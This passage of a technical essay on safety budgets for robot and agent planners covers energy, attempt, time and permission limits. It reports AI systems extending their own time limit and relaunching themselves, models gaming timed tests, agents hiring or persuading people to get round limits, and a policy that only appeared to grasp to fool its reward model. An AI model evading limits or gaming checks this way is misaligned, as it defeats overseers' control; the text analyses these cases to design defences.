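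To fix this, the budget should count the energy an action could release as well as the work the robot does. For the pot, that means counting its weight times the height it could fall, before the robot moves it near an edge. For the lever, it means counting any drop in the robot's own height. An energy budget isn't a useful measure for switches, because the power comes from somewhere else, so the robot needs permission for each machine it may start. The pot calculation depends on the robot noticing the edge, and a planner with poor spatial reasoning may well miss it.

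Energy budgets also fail for sharp edges, which need very little energy to do harm. In the silicone test, the kitchen knife met about 6 newtons of resistance for each millimetre of depth, assuming the resistance rose evenly. The 0.32 joules that are safe for blunt contact with a forearm would have driven the knife in 10 millimetres. Silicone isn't skin, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it is far too deep to be safe even with a generous margin of error. When a robot holds a blade near people, its budget has to be practically zero, and a minimum distance is easier to enforce.

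### Who refills the tank

An energy tank that a supervisor refills at the start of each episode has the same gap as an attempt counter that resets at the start of each episode. The planner must also have no control over the supervisor, and the supervisor shouldn't simply grant whatever the planner requests. It should tie refills to the person's original request, as with the attempt counter, and to measured progress, such as how far the drawer has moved.

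Many tanks also refill during use. Some recover part of the energy that damping removes from the robot's motion, and in the basic version any energy that flows back through the motors returns to the tank. Lowering a 2-kilogram pan by half a metre could add nearly 10 joules if the tank counts the torque that supports the load, and the robot could then use that energy on the drawer. This accounting is valid for passivity, because the energy did come back, but it does not protect the drawer. Engineers already use a virtual overflow valve that discards energy above a set level, but for a safety budget it would be simpler not to add recovered energy at all.

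Credits for returned energy also let a robot repeat a contact many times without draining the tank. If the robot presses on a springy panel and lets it push back, the energy returns each time, so the tank can be nearly full after a thousand presses, even though the panel may have cracked by then. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* notes that current standards don't address the strain and overuse injuries that repeated or prolonged contact can cause in people. A tank without credits would eventually stop the pressing, and an attempt counter would stop it sooner.

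### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law will soon make some of these precautions compulsory. The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* by BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. The July 2026 amendments did not change that date.

The annex *Essential health and safety requirements* (Council of the European Union, 2023) sets out the technical demands. One passage covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must keep their actions within a "defined task and movement space". The control systems must also be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of the safety software and keep it for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time.

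Another rule, which applies to all machines, comes close to requiring external limits. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Under this rule, a robot agent may rewrite its own skills, but it may not change its attempt counter or the refill rule of its energy tank if doing so could endanger someone. The manufacturer must also protect safety-critical software against tampering, and the machine must collect evidence of any change to its software.

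The annex requires instructions to state the essential characteristics of tools that people may fit to the machine. It also forbids a machine to drop or throw a piece it is holding. Neither rule has much to do with a planner that finds its own lever. The requirement to stay within the defined task could cover that case, depending on how the manufacturer words the task. Using a lever is arguably part of "opening household furniture", but it falls outside "opening drawers with the gripper, with no more than 50 newtons on any part". The annex sets no general limits on force or energy for such robots, and BAuA expects harmonised standards to supply the details.

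Some products also need an outside inspection, including safety components that use machine learning and evolve by themselves, according to a European Parliament summary. A learned monitor that decides when to stop the arm might be such a component, but a fixed energy tank under a language-model planner probably isn't. This gives designers another reason to keep the enforcement layer simple.

Under the July 2026 amendments, machinery no longer falls under the full set of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves workers in a "two-year limbo" without rules on matters such as data governance and quality management.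 The objection has some merit, because voluntary standards are a weak substitute for law. But the same amendments also postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in regulated products to August 2028, so keeping machinery under the Act would not have brought those protections any sooner.

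## A robot at a locked door: actions passed to people and to other machines

An energy tank or a force cap limits only the robot's own actions. When a robot asks a person to open a door, the person does the physical work and the robot uses very little of its budget. The protection the budget still gives then depends on how readily people agree to help.

### The dormitory experiment

In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues tested this at two Harvard dormitories. They placed a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot, beside doors that residents unlock by swiping a card. A hidden operator drove the robot and chose its replies, which a synthetic voice read out. Signs at the doors told residents not to let others follow them in, and less than a week before the study, students had received an e-mail about thieves who got in that way.

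When someone approached, the robot said, "Hello! Would you let me in?" If the person ignored it and walked on, it added a "please". The door closed too fast for the robot to get through alone, so it needed somebody to hold the door or press the automatic opener. In some trials the robot started inside and asked to leave. In others it asked to enter while carrying a box of cookies labeled with the name of a made-up delivery company, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery.

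The study covered 108 people in 72 trials. Of these people, 47 were alone and 61 came in groups of two to five.

| Request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Food-delivery robot asks to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

People helped the robot in 37 of the 61 trials in which it asked to enter. Groups helped significantly more often than people on their own, and the delivery disguise also made a significant difference. Booth and colleagues had expected people to be more willing to let the robot out than in. People on their own did let it out at a higher rate, but the difference could be due to chance. Booth and colleagues conclude that people were equally likely to do either, but 26 trials are too few to support that claim.

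In 15 trials someone mentioned, either to the robot or in the interview afterwards, that the robot might be a bomb. People helped it in 13 of those trials, compared with 29 of the other 57. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger. The difference is not statistically significant, and the interview may have widened it, because interviewers asked people who had helped about their concerns but asked people who had refused only for their reason. Still, people thought of a bomb and helped anyway in 13 trials, which is enough to show that suspicion is a weak safeguard. When people suspected a prank, they helped in three of eight trials.

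One group asked the robot, "Do you have swipe?", meaning a card for the door. The robot repeated its request without answering, and they let it in. Only one person in the study stopped to consider whether the robot had permission to enter, according to Harvard's engineering school, SEAS.

People are no stricter with other people than with robots. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Novelty probably helped the robot, since one participant let it in just to share the video. Most participants were students, and the rates might differ for other robots or buildings.

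Because a person drove the robot, the experiment measures how people respond to requests, not whether a planner would make them itself. But asking is an obvious move for a language model. If its only rule were that the robot must not open locked doors, it could get the robot inside without breaking the rule by asking a person to open the door.

### Robots designed to ask

Other robots depend on the same kind of help for good reasons. Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots carried objects and messages around an office building, but they had no arms and so couldn't press a lift button. *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) describes how a CoBot waited by the lift for someone to come by, asked them to press the call button and hold the doors, and drove in. It then asked for the right floor and for someone to hold the doors again. If nobody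 came, it drove to an office and asked the person there to walk back to the lift with it.

To choose an office, the robot compared the expected cost of each one. Leaving out a term for helpers who arrive at the lift and find someone already there, the cost is

C = T + α × [A + w × (B + (1 − e) × F) + (1 − w) × N] + (1 − α) × N.

T is the cost of driving to the office, and α is the probability that someone is in. A is the cost of interrupting that person, and w is the probability that they agree. B is the cost of their walk to the lift, e is the probability that they manage the task, and F is the cost if they don't. N is the cost of trying elsewhere. A and w depend on whether the person is busy and on how often and how recently the robot has asked them.

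The formula includes the burden on people but not whether they are entitled to grant the request. That omission didn't matter for the CoBots, because anyone in the building could press a lift button. The robots needed help with the button only because they had no arms, whereas the lock on the dormitory door enforced a rule about who could enter. A planner that treats both as missing capabilities will ask for help in the same way, just as RoboTool would use a lever whether 50 newtons was the arm's maximum force or a safety limit.

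A ban on asking for help would stop a robot from asking someone to let it through the dormitory door, but it would make the CoBots useless. Those robots performed tens of thousands of hours of useful service, according to MIT Technology Review. The ban would also undermine most of the budgets in the earlier cases, since a robot that has used up its three pulls is supposed to stop and ask someone. The limit has to distinguish between kinds of request and count what people and machines do in response.

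### A sum over actors

Let mᵢ be the amount of the limited quantity that actor i contributes to a result, where an actor is a robot, a person or another machine. Separate limits require

mᵢ ≤ Lᵢ for every actor i.

But the drawer has to withstand the total,

M = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ,

which can be as high as L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ. A designer who wants to protect the drawer needs M ≤ L, with a single L for all the actors together.

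Suppose the household robot pulls the stuck drawer three times and stops, as its limit requires. It then passes the task to a second robot, which has its own limit of three and also uses it up. Finally the first robot asks a guest to give the handle three good tugs. No actor has exceeded three attempts, but the drawer has taken nine. If every pull carries a 4% risk of breaking it, the total risk is

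1 − 0.96⁹ ≈ 31%,

compared with 11.5% for the three pulls that the designer had in mind. If only the first robot has a counter, the total has no upper bound, because each new helper adds pulls that nothing records.

How to combine the contributions depends on the quantity. Attempts add up, and so does the work that several actors put into the same object. Forces add up only when they act at the same time, and their directions matter. A time limit that protects a motor from overheating can apply to that motor alone, but a limit on how long the kitchen is blocked needs one clock that runs from the first robot's arrival until the last one leaves. For the locked door, the designer can count unauthorised entries and set L to zero. An entry then counts whether the robot, a student or the automatic opener moved the door.

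### Hired hands

A machine no longer needs a person nearby to ask for help. In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a hired online worker to complete a check meant to keep software out. RentAHuman, a marketplace where software agents can hire people for physical jobs, opened in February 2026. It now advertises more than 787,000 profiles and offers a direct interface for agents. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* describes an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid a person to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

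It is unclear how much of the hiring agents do. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 jobs publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Of these, 99 had come through interfaces meant for software, although a person could have been behind any of them. The site's records labelled the poster as human in 300 cases, including all 99. Workers therefore couldn't tell who was employing them, and they saw a description of the task but not its purpose. The jobs had attracted 50,953 applications, but the site listed only 37 as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker hired.

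Some of the jobs were plainly abusive, such as those involving fraud or impersonation. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 jobs with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after labelling the same jobs by hand, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. Screening one advertisement at a time also misses a request split across several jobs, so the platform would have to review those jobs together.

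Other agents manage people directly. The company Andon Labs gave its office agent, Bengt, a phone and a camera and told it to get a gym assembled. According to the company's account, *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, the agent found a worker online, phoned him with instructions, watched his progress through the camera and paid him. It didn't tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching. The worker had guessed from its voice that it was an AI and had no complaints. The company says it will make sure the agent discloses both facts next time.

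Andon Labs has since put its agent Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. Another of its agents runs a café, where a lead agent has sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. According to Fortune (2026), the lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent which hires people gains all their physical abilities, including driving and moving objects. In the formula for W(L), the set of available plans P then includes most of what people will do for money, so a language model's clumsiness with a robot arm no longer keeps P small. The paper also analyzes hiring through agency law, in which the user, the software agent and the hired person may all be part of one chain of command. This is also a useful way to think about budgets,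 because a task passed down the chain is still part of the original request.

A spending limit does little to contain such plans. The median job in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample paid 25 dollars per worker, so an agent with 100 dollars could hire four people at that price. How hard those people pull on a drawer has no fixed relation to what the agent spends on them.

Hired people bring judgment that a second robot may lack. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for Andon Labs' café, which has no stove, and then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. They could object because they knew the oven and could see the whole plan, whereas a stranger who has agreed to carry one box up a flight of stairs knows much less.

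Pay also affects whether helpers refuse. RentAHuman releases the money when the task is complete, so a worker who stops because something looks unsafe risks losing it. Luna's employees have guaranteed pay and a formal contract with Andon Labs, which makes it easier for them to refuse. A designer who counts on helpers to catch bad requests should make sure they lose nothing by refusing.

### What the robot should tell the helper

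A request for help should state which limit the robot has reached and what that limit protects. For the drawer, it might read: "This robot has stopped after three hard pulls. More pulling could tear off the front. You can check the drawer, allow one more pull or leave it shut." A guest who hears only "Could you open this for me?" will probably pull harder.

The dormitory results suggest that the planner shouldn't write this explanation by itself. People who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for. Once it had cookies and a reason for its visit, the share of lone residents who let it in rose from 19% to 76%, even though the company didn't exist. A plausible reason persuades people whether or not it is true. The software that enforces the limit should therefore supply the facts from its own records, and the planner should have no way to change or omit them. The planner can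 still choose when to ask.

An honest explanation isn't enough if the listener has no right to decide. The students' cards were for their own use and didn't entitle them to admit a robot. Booth and colleagues see a need for access systems that can check the credentials of both a robot and its operator. The lock could then check whether the robot has swipe access, so students would no longer have to decide whether to let it in.

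For other limits, the designer can store a list of the people who may raise them. The householder may allow more pulls at the drawer, while a building's security office decides about its doors. Nobody in the kitchen should be able to raise the force limit for a trapped hand. Requests that don't affect any limit, such as asking for a lift button to be pressed, can go to anyone willing to help.

This also determines when a person's effort should count against the robot's budget. If the robot asks a guest who doesn't know about the limit to pull, the guest's pulls use up the drawer's three attempts as the robot's own would. If the owner knows about the limit and decides to yank the drawer open anyway, that effort doesn't count, because the budget has already served its purpose. The owner is entitled to break the drawer, and the robot would be overstepping if it tried to prevent this.

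The designer can't put a force sensor on the guest, but can count the robot's requests. Each request to pull the handle should use up one attempt as soon as the robot makes it. This will sometimes count a pull that never happens, which is reasonable because it avoids having to measure people.

### One budget for several machines

The persistent counter described for the drawer, which is tied to the drawer and the person's request, also works for several machines if they all have to consult it. The simplest method is to have each machine reserve what it needs before it acts. The counter grants a reservation r only if

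spent + reserved + r ≤ L.

With a limit of three attempts, one robot might reserve two and another might reserve one. A request for a fourth attempt is refused, whichever machine makes it. A robot that finishes early returns its unused attempts.

Force changes too fast for a robot to rely on a shared counter, which it would have to check a thousand times a second. Each robot should reserve a share of the force limit before it touches the drawer, and its own controller should enforce that share. If one robot has reserved 30 of the 50 newtons allowed, a second can have at most 20, whatever direction each one pulls. This is stricter than necessary when robots pull in opposite directions, and each contact still needs its own limit. Letting only one robot touch the drawer at a time is easier and has little downside in a kitchen.

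A robot that loses contact with the counter can use the attempts it has already reserved but must not reserve more. The counter should treat those attempts as used until someone has checked the drawer. If it released them after a timeout, another robot could use the same attempts again.

The same rule should apply to sub-agents and hired workers. When the lead agent at a café hands a job to a logistics agent, the new agent's allowance should come out of the lead agent's remaining budget. If each new sub-agent started with a fresh allowance, creating one would have the same effect as restarting an episode.

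If a single planner commands all the machines, as Isola expects a cloud model to do with any connected robot, the counter can sit between the planner and the machines, where every command passes. It is harder to protect a drawer from machines that belong to different people or use different planners, because each machine has to recognise the drawer and be set up to use the same counter. A money-transfer firm can add up the payments its agents handle only because they all report to it. Without a shared counter, each machine needs its own limit, fixed in advance so that the limits add up to no more than L. With two robots and three attempts, one robot gets two attempts and the other gets one.

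Logs let people check all this afterwards. For every request, the log should record what the robot asked for, whom it asked, what it told them, how they answered and which budget the action counted towards. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Andon Labs already has software that continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule.

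The same report gives an example of why the count has to be stored outside the model. Luna wrote an attendance policy for its employees and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before the lab prompted Luna to look for its own policies. Luna then recommended dismissal, which lab staff reviewed and carried out.

Logs about people need their own limits. It is enough to record that a guest agreed to pull a handle, and a video of the guest's kitchen would usually be excessive. People should also know that the robot is keeping a record. Bengt's worker did not know that one was being kept.

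### The burden of being asked

With each of these repairs, the robot asks people more questions. Rosenthal and Veloso surveyed 50 people about helping a CoBot, and their willingness depended on whether they were in a meeting and on how often and how recently the robot had asked. Most said they would walk up to 15 metres to help. If they had left their office and found somebody already at the lift, only 47% said they would help again within eight hours, compared with 69% if nobody had been there. The questions were hypothetical, and people may lose patience sooner in practice.

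The CoBots reduced the burden on people by first waiting at the lift, where someone was often about to press the button anyway. Permission is harder to get this conveniently, because the person nearest the drawer may be a child or a guest while the owner is at work. The robot should usually message the owner, leave the drawer alone and work on something else. This slows the task, but opening a stuck drawer is rarely urgent.

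Too many requests for permission can also make the answers unreliable. Suppose an owner gets 50 requests a day, one of them dangerous. If the owner skims them and catches the dangerous one half the time, a dangerous request gets through every two days on average. Now suppose the designer filters out routine requests, leaving five a day. If the owner reads these carefully and catches the dangerous one nine times in ten, one gets through every ten days. These numbers are invented, and the improvement depends on the filter never removing the dangerous request, but they illustrate why a designer should have the robot ask permission only for actions that could do real damage. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs follows a similar policy with Luna, whose significant purchases still need the team's approval. The log can show when approval has become routine, for example if someone has accepted 40 requests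 in a row, each within two seconds.

Few of the students in Booth's experiment were probably tired of requests from robots, yet most groups let the plain robot in. So making fewer requests won't produce careful answers unless the person also knows what is at stake and that the decision is theirs. Sending the request to one named person helps, because nobody can then assume that someone else will deal with it.

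A refusal also has to count. When someone turned a CoBot down, it moved on to the next office, which is sensible for a lift button. With permission, the same habit would let the robot keep asking until someone agreed. Only 3 of 16 lone residents let the plain robot in, but if it asked five such people one after another, and each decided independently, the probability that at least one would agree is

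1 − (13/16)⁵ ≈ 65%.

A refusal should apply to the request itself, no matter whom the robot asks, and only someone with more authority than the person who refused should be able to overturn it. The robot should also treat silence as a refusal. When no one was nearby, a CoBot could e-mail the whole office. That is a good way to find someone to press a button but a poor way to ask for permission, because the most lenient reader would decide for everyone.

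## A research agent that extended its own time limit, and effects that outlast the clock

The planner may be able to edit the clock that limits it, and whatever the robot has set in motion may continue after its time is up. Time may therefore not be the hardest budget to get round, even though no lever or helper can slow a clock down.

### The AI Scientist

In August 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI and its university partners released the AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to propose a machine learning experiment, write the code, run it and write a paper about the results. Each run had a two-hour limit. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when experiments ran over, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one such edit, which changed the limit from two hours to four.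 Neither paper reports how often this happened, though the system wrote hundreds of papers in a week.

The case is milder than it sounds, because the instructions that Sakana AI released don't mention the time limit. The timer in the published example also appears to be in the experiment file, which the system was supposed to edit. A person with the same file and instructions might have thought the two-hour limit was just another setting.

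The system's tendency to fix whatever stopped a run was useful elsewhere. In one set of experiments, the researchers had forgotten to create a folder for the results, and in every run that produced a paper, the system fixed this error when it came up. A missing folder and an expired time limit both look like errors in a log, and the system had no indication that only the time limit was deliberate.

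The 2024 paper describes the system as having "minimal direct sandboxing" and recommends strict isolation, with the code running in a sealed-off environment, a cap on storage, and no internet access except to a literature database. The developers later told Dharna and colleagues that such attempts were easy to spot and patch at that level of capability, but wondered how oversight would keep up with more advanced systems.

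Isolation protects the rest of the computer, but not a timer inside the sandbox with the code. The time limit also has to cover everything a run starts, rather than apply to each process separately. In another run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself over and over until a person stepped in. If every copy had its own two hours, the total time would have no limit.

Evaluations of newer models report similar behaviour. According to the summary *Reward Hacking*, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model gaming a timed test of code speed. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists timing problems among the common ways models game such tests. For cheating of every kind, The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 on cybersecurity tasks, and METR (2026)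 detected a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

### A clock the planner can't edit

Robot skills often accept a timeout as a setting, such as "pull the handle for up to 30 seconds". A timeout that the planner chooses helps it plan but doesn't limit it. An external clock runs in the controller or a separate program, starts when the person makes the request, and can't be changed by the planner. It should also use a timer that only counts upwards, because the time of day on a computer can jump when someone corrects it.

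Some tasks need longer than the designer expected, so the planner needs a permitted way to ask for more time. As with a force limit, the message it receives should make clear that the limit is deliberate and name the person who can extend it.

### What the clock counts

A clock that the planner can't edit may still count the wrong seconds. Suppose the household robot has 60 seconds to open the stuck drawer. The planner calls a pulling skill six times, and each call runs until its 30-second timeout. In every call the arm moves for 10 seconds and then strains against the handle for 20 without moving. The model takes 20 seconds to think between calls. The reading depends on what the designer chose to count:

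| What the clock counts | Reading |
|---|---|
| The longest single call | 30 seconds |
| Arm movement | 60 seconds |
| All calls added together | 180 seconds |
| Wall-clock time | 280 seconds |

With either of the first two clocks, the robot stays within its limit. A timeout on each call is still useful for ending a stuck skill, but it has the same weakness as an attempt counter that resets between episodes.

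Counting only motion time does not protect the motors here, because it skips the 120 seconds when they strain without turning. A motor in that state does no mechanical work, so nearly all the electrical power it draws becomes heat, and those seconds are the hottest part of the run. To protect the motors, the designer should count time under load or, better, measure their temperature. Only wall-clock time can limit how long the arm blocks the kitchen.

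### What continues after the robot stops

Suppose the robot switches on a one-kilowatt heating plate under a pan and runs out of time a moment later. The arm stops, but the plate stays on for half an hour before anyone notices. In that time it delivers

1,000 watts × 1,800 seconds = 1.8 megajoules.

If the pan holds half a litre of water at room temperature and all the heat goes into the water, the pan boils dry after about 22 minutes. It then heats up empty for the remaining eight minutes, although the robot never exceeded its time limit.

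If h(t) is the rate at which harm builds up and T is the moment when the clock runs out, the total harm is

H = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt + ∫ₜ₌ᵀ^∞ h(t) dt.

A time limit restricts how long the robot can act, but the effects of its actions can continue afterward. Lowering T from 60 seconds to 30 would not stop the robot from turning on the heating plate, since pressing a switch takes a second. It might even make things worse, because the robot would have less time to switch the plate off again.

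Motion and gravity can have the same effect. A jar the robot has knocked onto its side may roll at 20 centimetres per second towards an edge 60 centimetres away and fall three seconds after the arm has stopped. A heavy pot left half over the edge may stay there until someone brushes past it. In both cases the robot has released or left behind stored energy, which a clock doesn't measure.

In one run, The AI Scientist's code saved a copy of the model at every training step, which filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Those files would have stayed on the disk even if the run had ended on time.

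### Three ways to stop a machine

Stopping the robot is itself an action with consequences, and machine safety engineers distinguish three ways of doing it. The categories come from an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* gives the short definitions, and Universal Robots also lists when its own arms use each category:

| Category | How the robot stops | Power afterwards | Use on these arms |
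|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and the brakes engage | Off | A fault, or a safety limit exceeded |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm down under control | Off once the arm is still | Emergency stop |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm down under control | On, holding position | Safeguard stop, for example when someone comes close |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest things working properly. But each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. An arm that was about to pass beside a person's head could swing closer to it. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path. According to an ABB manual, emergency stops are category 0 by default, but category 1 is preferred.

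None of the three is instant. If an arm moves at speed v, takes a time t to react and then slows down at a steady rate a, it travels another

d = v × t + v² / (2a).

An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels another 20 centimetres if it starts braking after a tenth of a second and decelerates at 5 metres per second squared. At 2 metres per second it travels 60 centimetres, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

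Actual stopping distances also depend on the load, brake condition and joint friction, so manufacturers publish measured or simulated values. ABB's *Product specification* for one of its arms covers 100%, 66% and 33% of the robot's maximum values, and notes that a category 0 stop isn't always the worst case. Legged robots need more room. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users of its four-legged RBQ to expect a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground and possibly more on slopes.

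These distances matter most when people can approach the robot. NIST, the US standards institute, describes speed and separation monitoring, which prevents contact by limiting the robot's speed and keeping it far enough from people. In the example with the arm moving at 1 metre per second, the stop takes 0.3 seconds in all. A person walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second covers 48 centimetres in that time, so the stop has to begin while they are still at least 68 centimetres apart. Similarly, a designer who wants the arm to be still at 60 seconds has to trigger the stop earlier.

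### When an abrupt stop is the dangerous choice

A walking humanoid keeps its balance by constantly moving, so cutting its power makes it fall. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. A 60-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres releases about 470 joules. Existing rules for industrial robots mostly assume a machine bolted to the floor. ISO's standard for robots that have to balance actively was still a committee draft in June 2026.

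A robot arm on a solid base can have the same problem because of what it is holding. If the time limit expires while the household robot is carrying a pan of hot oil, a category 0 stop may spill it. A category 2 stop spills less but leaves the arm holding hot oil in the middle of the kitchen. If the arm is propping up a heavy lid, cutting power to the motors may drop the lid on someone's fingers. If the arm has trapped someone's hand against the worktop, a stop of any category can leave the hand trapped, since locked brakes and a held position both keep the arm where it is.

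An expired time limit is rarely an emergency, however. Unlike a collision or a broken sensor, it comes at a time the designer knows in advance. The robot can therefore use its last seconds to put down the pan, and a category 0 stop can remain the response to faults.

### What a deadline teaches a learning agent

Whether a robot uses its last seconds this way depends partly on how its training treated deadlines. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) analysed this in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* for agents that learn from reward. Researchers usually train such agents in episodes of fixed length, and many of the agents can't observe how much time is left. To those agents, a situation looks the same with 200 steps left as with one.

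They illustrate the problem with a game that has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap that costs 1 point at every further step. With T steps in the episode, an agent that jumps at step k scores

1 − (T − k).

The best plan is to wait and jump at the last step, which scores 1. An agent that can see the remaining time learns this plan, but one that can't does best to stay in A for good.

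The agent that sees the clock succeeds at the game, but its behavior would be worrying in a robot with a time limit. The trap still exists after the last step, but its penalties no longer count, so the agent learns to take the penalized action just before time runs out. Similarly, a robot could switch on a heating plate in the last second, and the effects after the time limit would not count against it.

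Another of their tasks shows how an agent can take more risk near a deadline. A car is stuck in a slow queue and earns a reward only if it reaches its exit in time. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. When the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better, at 80% against 50%. With two steps left, staying in the queue first gives a 90% chance of arriving in time, and overtaking first gives 88%. The agent that could observe the time left learned to adjust its choice to the time and distance remaining, while agents without that information settled on various fixed mixtures of the two actions.

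The most physical example is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When it could see the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, a move Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". It would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

Hiding the clock from an agent is a poor remedy. Across 19 simulated control tasks, agents given the remaining time generally performed better and learned more steadily. In a small grid world with three moves per episode, an agent without a clock headed for goals it had no time to reach and was penalized for every move.

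Pardo and colleagues' other remedy changes what the agent learns from the final step. Let r be the reward for that step, s′ the state it leads to, and v(s′) the agent's estimate of all the reward still to come from there. The agent adjusts its estimates towards a target y. If the time limit counts as the end of the task, the target is

y = r.

If it counts as an interruption, the target is

y = r + γ v(s′),

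where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Under the first rule, the state in which the agent ends up is worth nothing, so falling over costs no more than landing on its foot. Under the second, a Hopper in mid-fall has little reward to look forward to, and the agent learns to stay upright. After training on episodes of just 200 steps with this rule, Hopper could hop for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time.

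However, an agent trained to treat the time limit as an interruption acts as though it could always carry on, so it has no reason to prepare for the limit. This is right for a hopping robot that nobody intends to stop. A household robot trained this way wouldn't gamble in the last second, but it might well be carrying hot oil when its time ran out.

A robot that really will stop needs to see the remaining time and also to pay for the state it leaves behind. Control engineers do this with a terminal cost C, which changes the target at the time limit to

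y = r − C(s′).

If the trap in the two-state game keeps deducting 1 point per step for ten steps after the deadline, setting C to 10 for state B accounts for that loss. A last-second jump then scores −9, so the agent stays where it is.

All of these agents learned simple tasks in simulation, so the results show what each training rule rewards but not how a language model responds to a countdown in its prompt. A large enough reward for finishing the task can also outweigh a terminal penalty, as with Spot's penalty for a fall, so the designer still has to enforce the ending from outside.

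### One clock per goal, and a safe state when it runs out

The repair has two parts. First, a single 60-second wall-clock limit should cover everything done for the person's original request, including every skill call, new plan and helper machine. Separate limits can protect the motors. Second, the robot must already be in a safe state, which the designer defines beforehand, when the time runs out. In a kitchen, this could mean that the gripper is empty, nothing is rolling or balanced near an edge, nobody is trapped, and everything the robot switched on is either off or on its own timer.

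To guarantee this, the software that enforces the clock should check each action before it starts. It allows the action only if

t_left ≥ t_action + t_safe,

where t_action is the longest the action can take and t_safe is the time needed to reach the safe state afterwards. If 15 seconds remain, moving the pan takes up to 8 and putting it down and folding the arm takes 10, the robot shouldn't pick up the pan. Once only t_safe remains, the software should accept nothing except the steps that lead to the safe state. Otherwise the planner could use the reserve for one more pull at the drawer.

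The heating plate needs a cut-off that works even if the robot breaks down. One option is a switched socket that turns off unless the enforcement software renews its permission every minute. If the robot fails, the plate delivers at most another 60 kilojoules, a thirtieth of the 1.8 megajoules. The software should renew the permission only while the request's clock is running. If a soup has to simmer for an hour, the original request must allow an hour, or a person must agree to watch it.

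Reserving time for an orderly ending makes the robot less productive, since a 10-second reserve leaves 50 seconds of a 60-second limit for the task. The language model can't direct the ending because a single decision can take it longer than 10 seconds, so the controller needs ready-made routines for putting things down and backing away.

Such routines are for ordinary objects in ordinary positions, and a planner that improvises will sometimes create a situation they don't cover. If the robot has wedged a metal bar behind the drawer front, letting go might drop the bar on someone's foot, and holding on might split the wood. The robot should ask a person before wedging the bar in, while it can still stop without harm.

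## What a monitor sees: a grasping arm before one camera, and a harness that checks each action

Requiring a robot to reach a safe state before its time runs out works only if a monitor can recognise that state. The other budgets also depend on sensor readings, and very different situations can produce the same reading. In the simplest example, a simulated robot hand that researchers trained in 2017 to grasp an object learned instead to look as if it were grasping it.

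### A hand that only appeared to grasp

The training method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Nobody writes a reward by hand. Instead, a person watches pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one that looks closer to the goal. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the robot's policy learns to score well with the reward model. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards the model predicts for two clips, the probability it gives to the person preferring clip 1 is

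e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Equal rewards give 50%, and a reward 2 higher for clip 1 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model's rewards until these probabilities fit people's answers.

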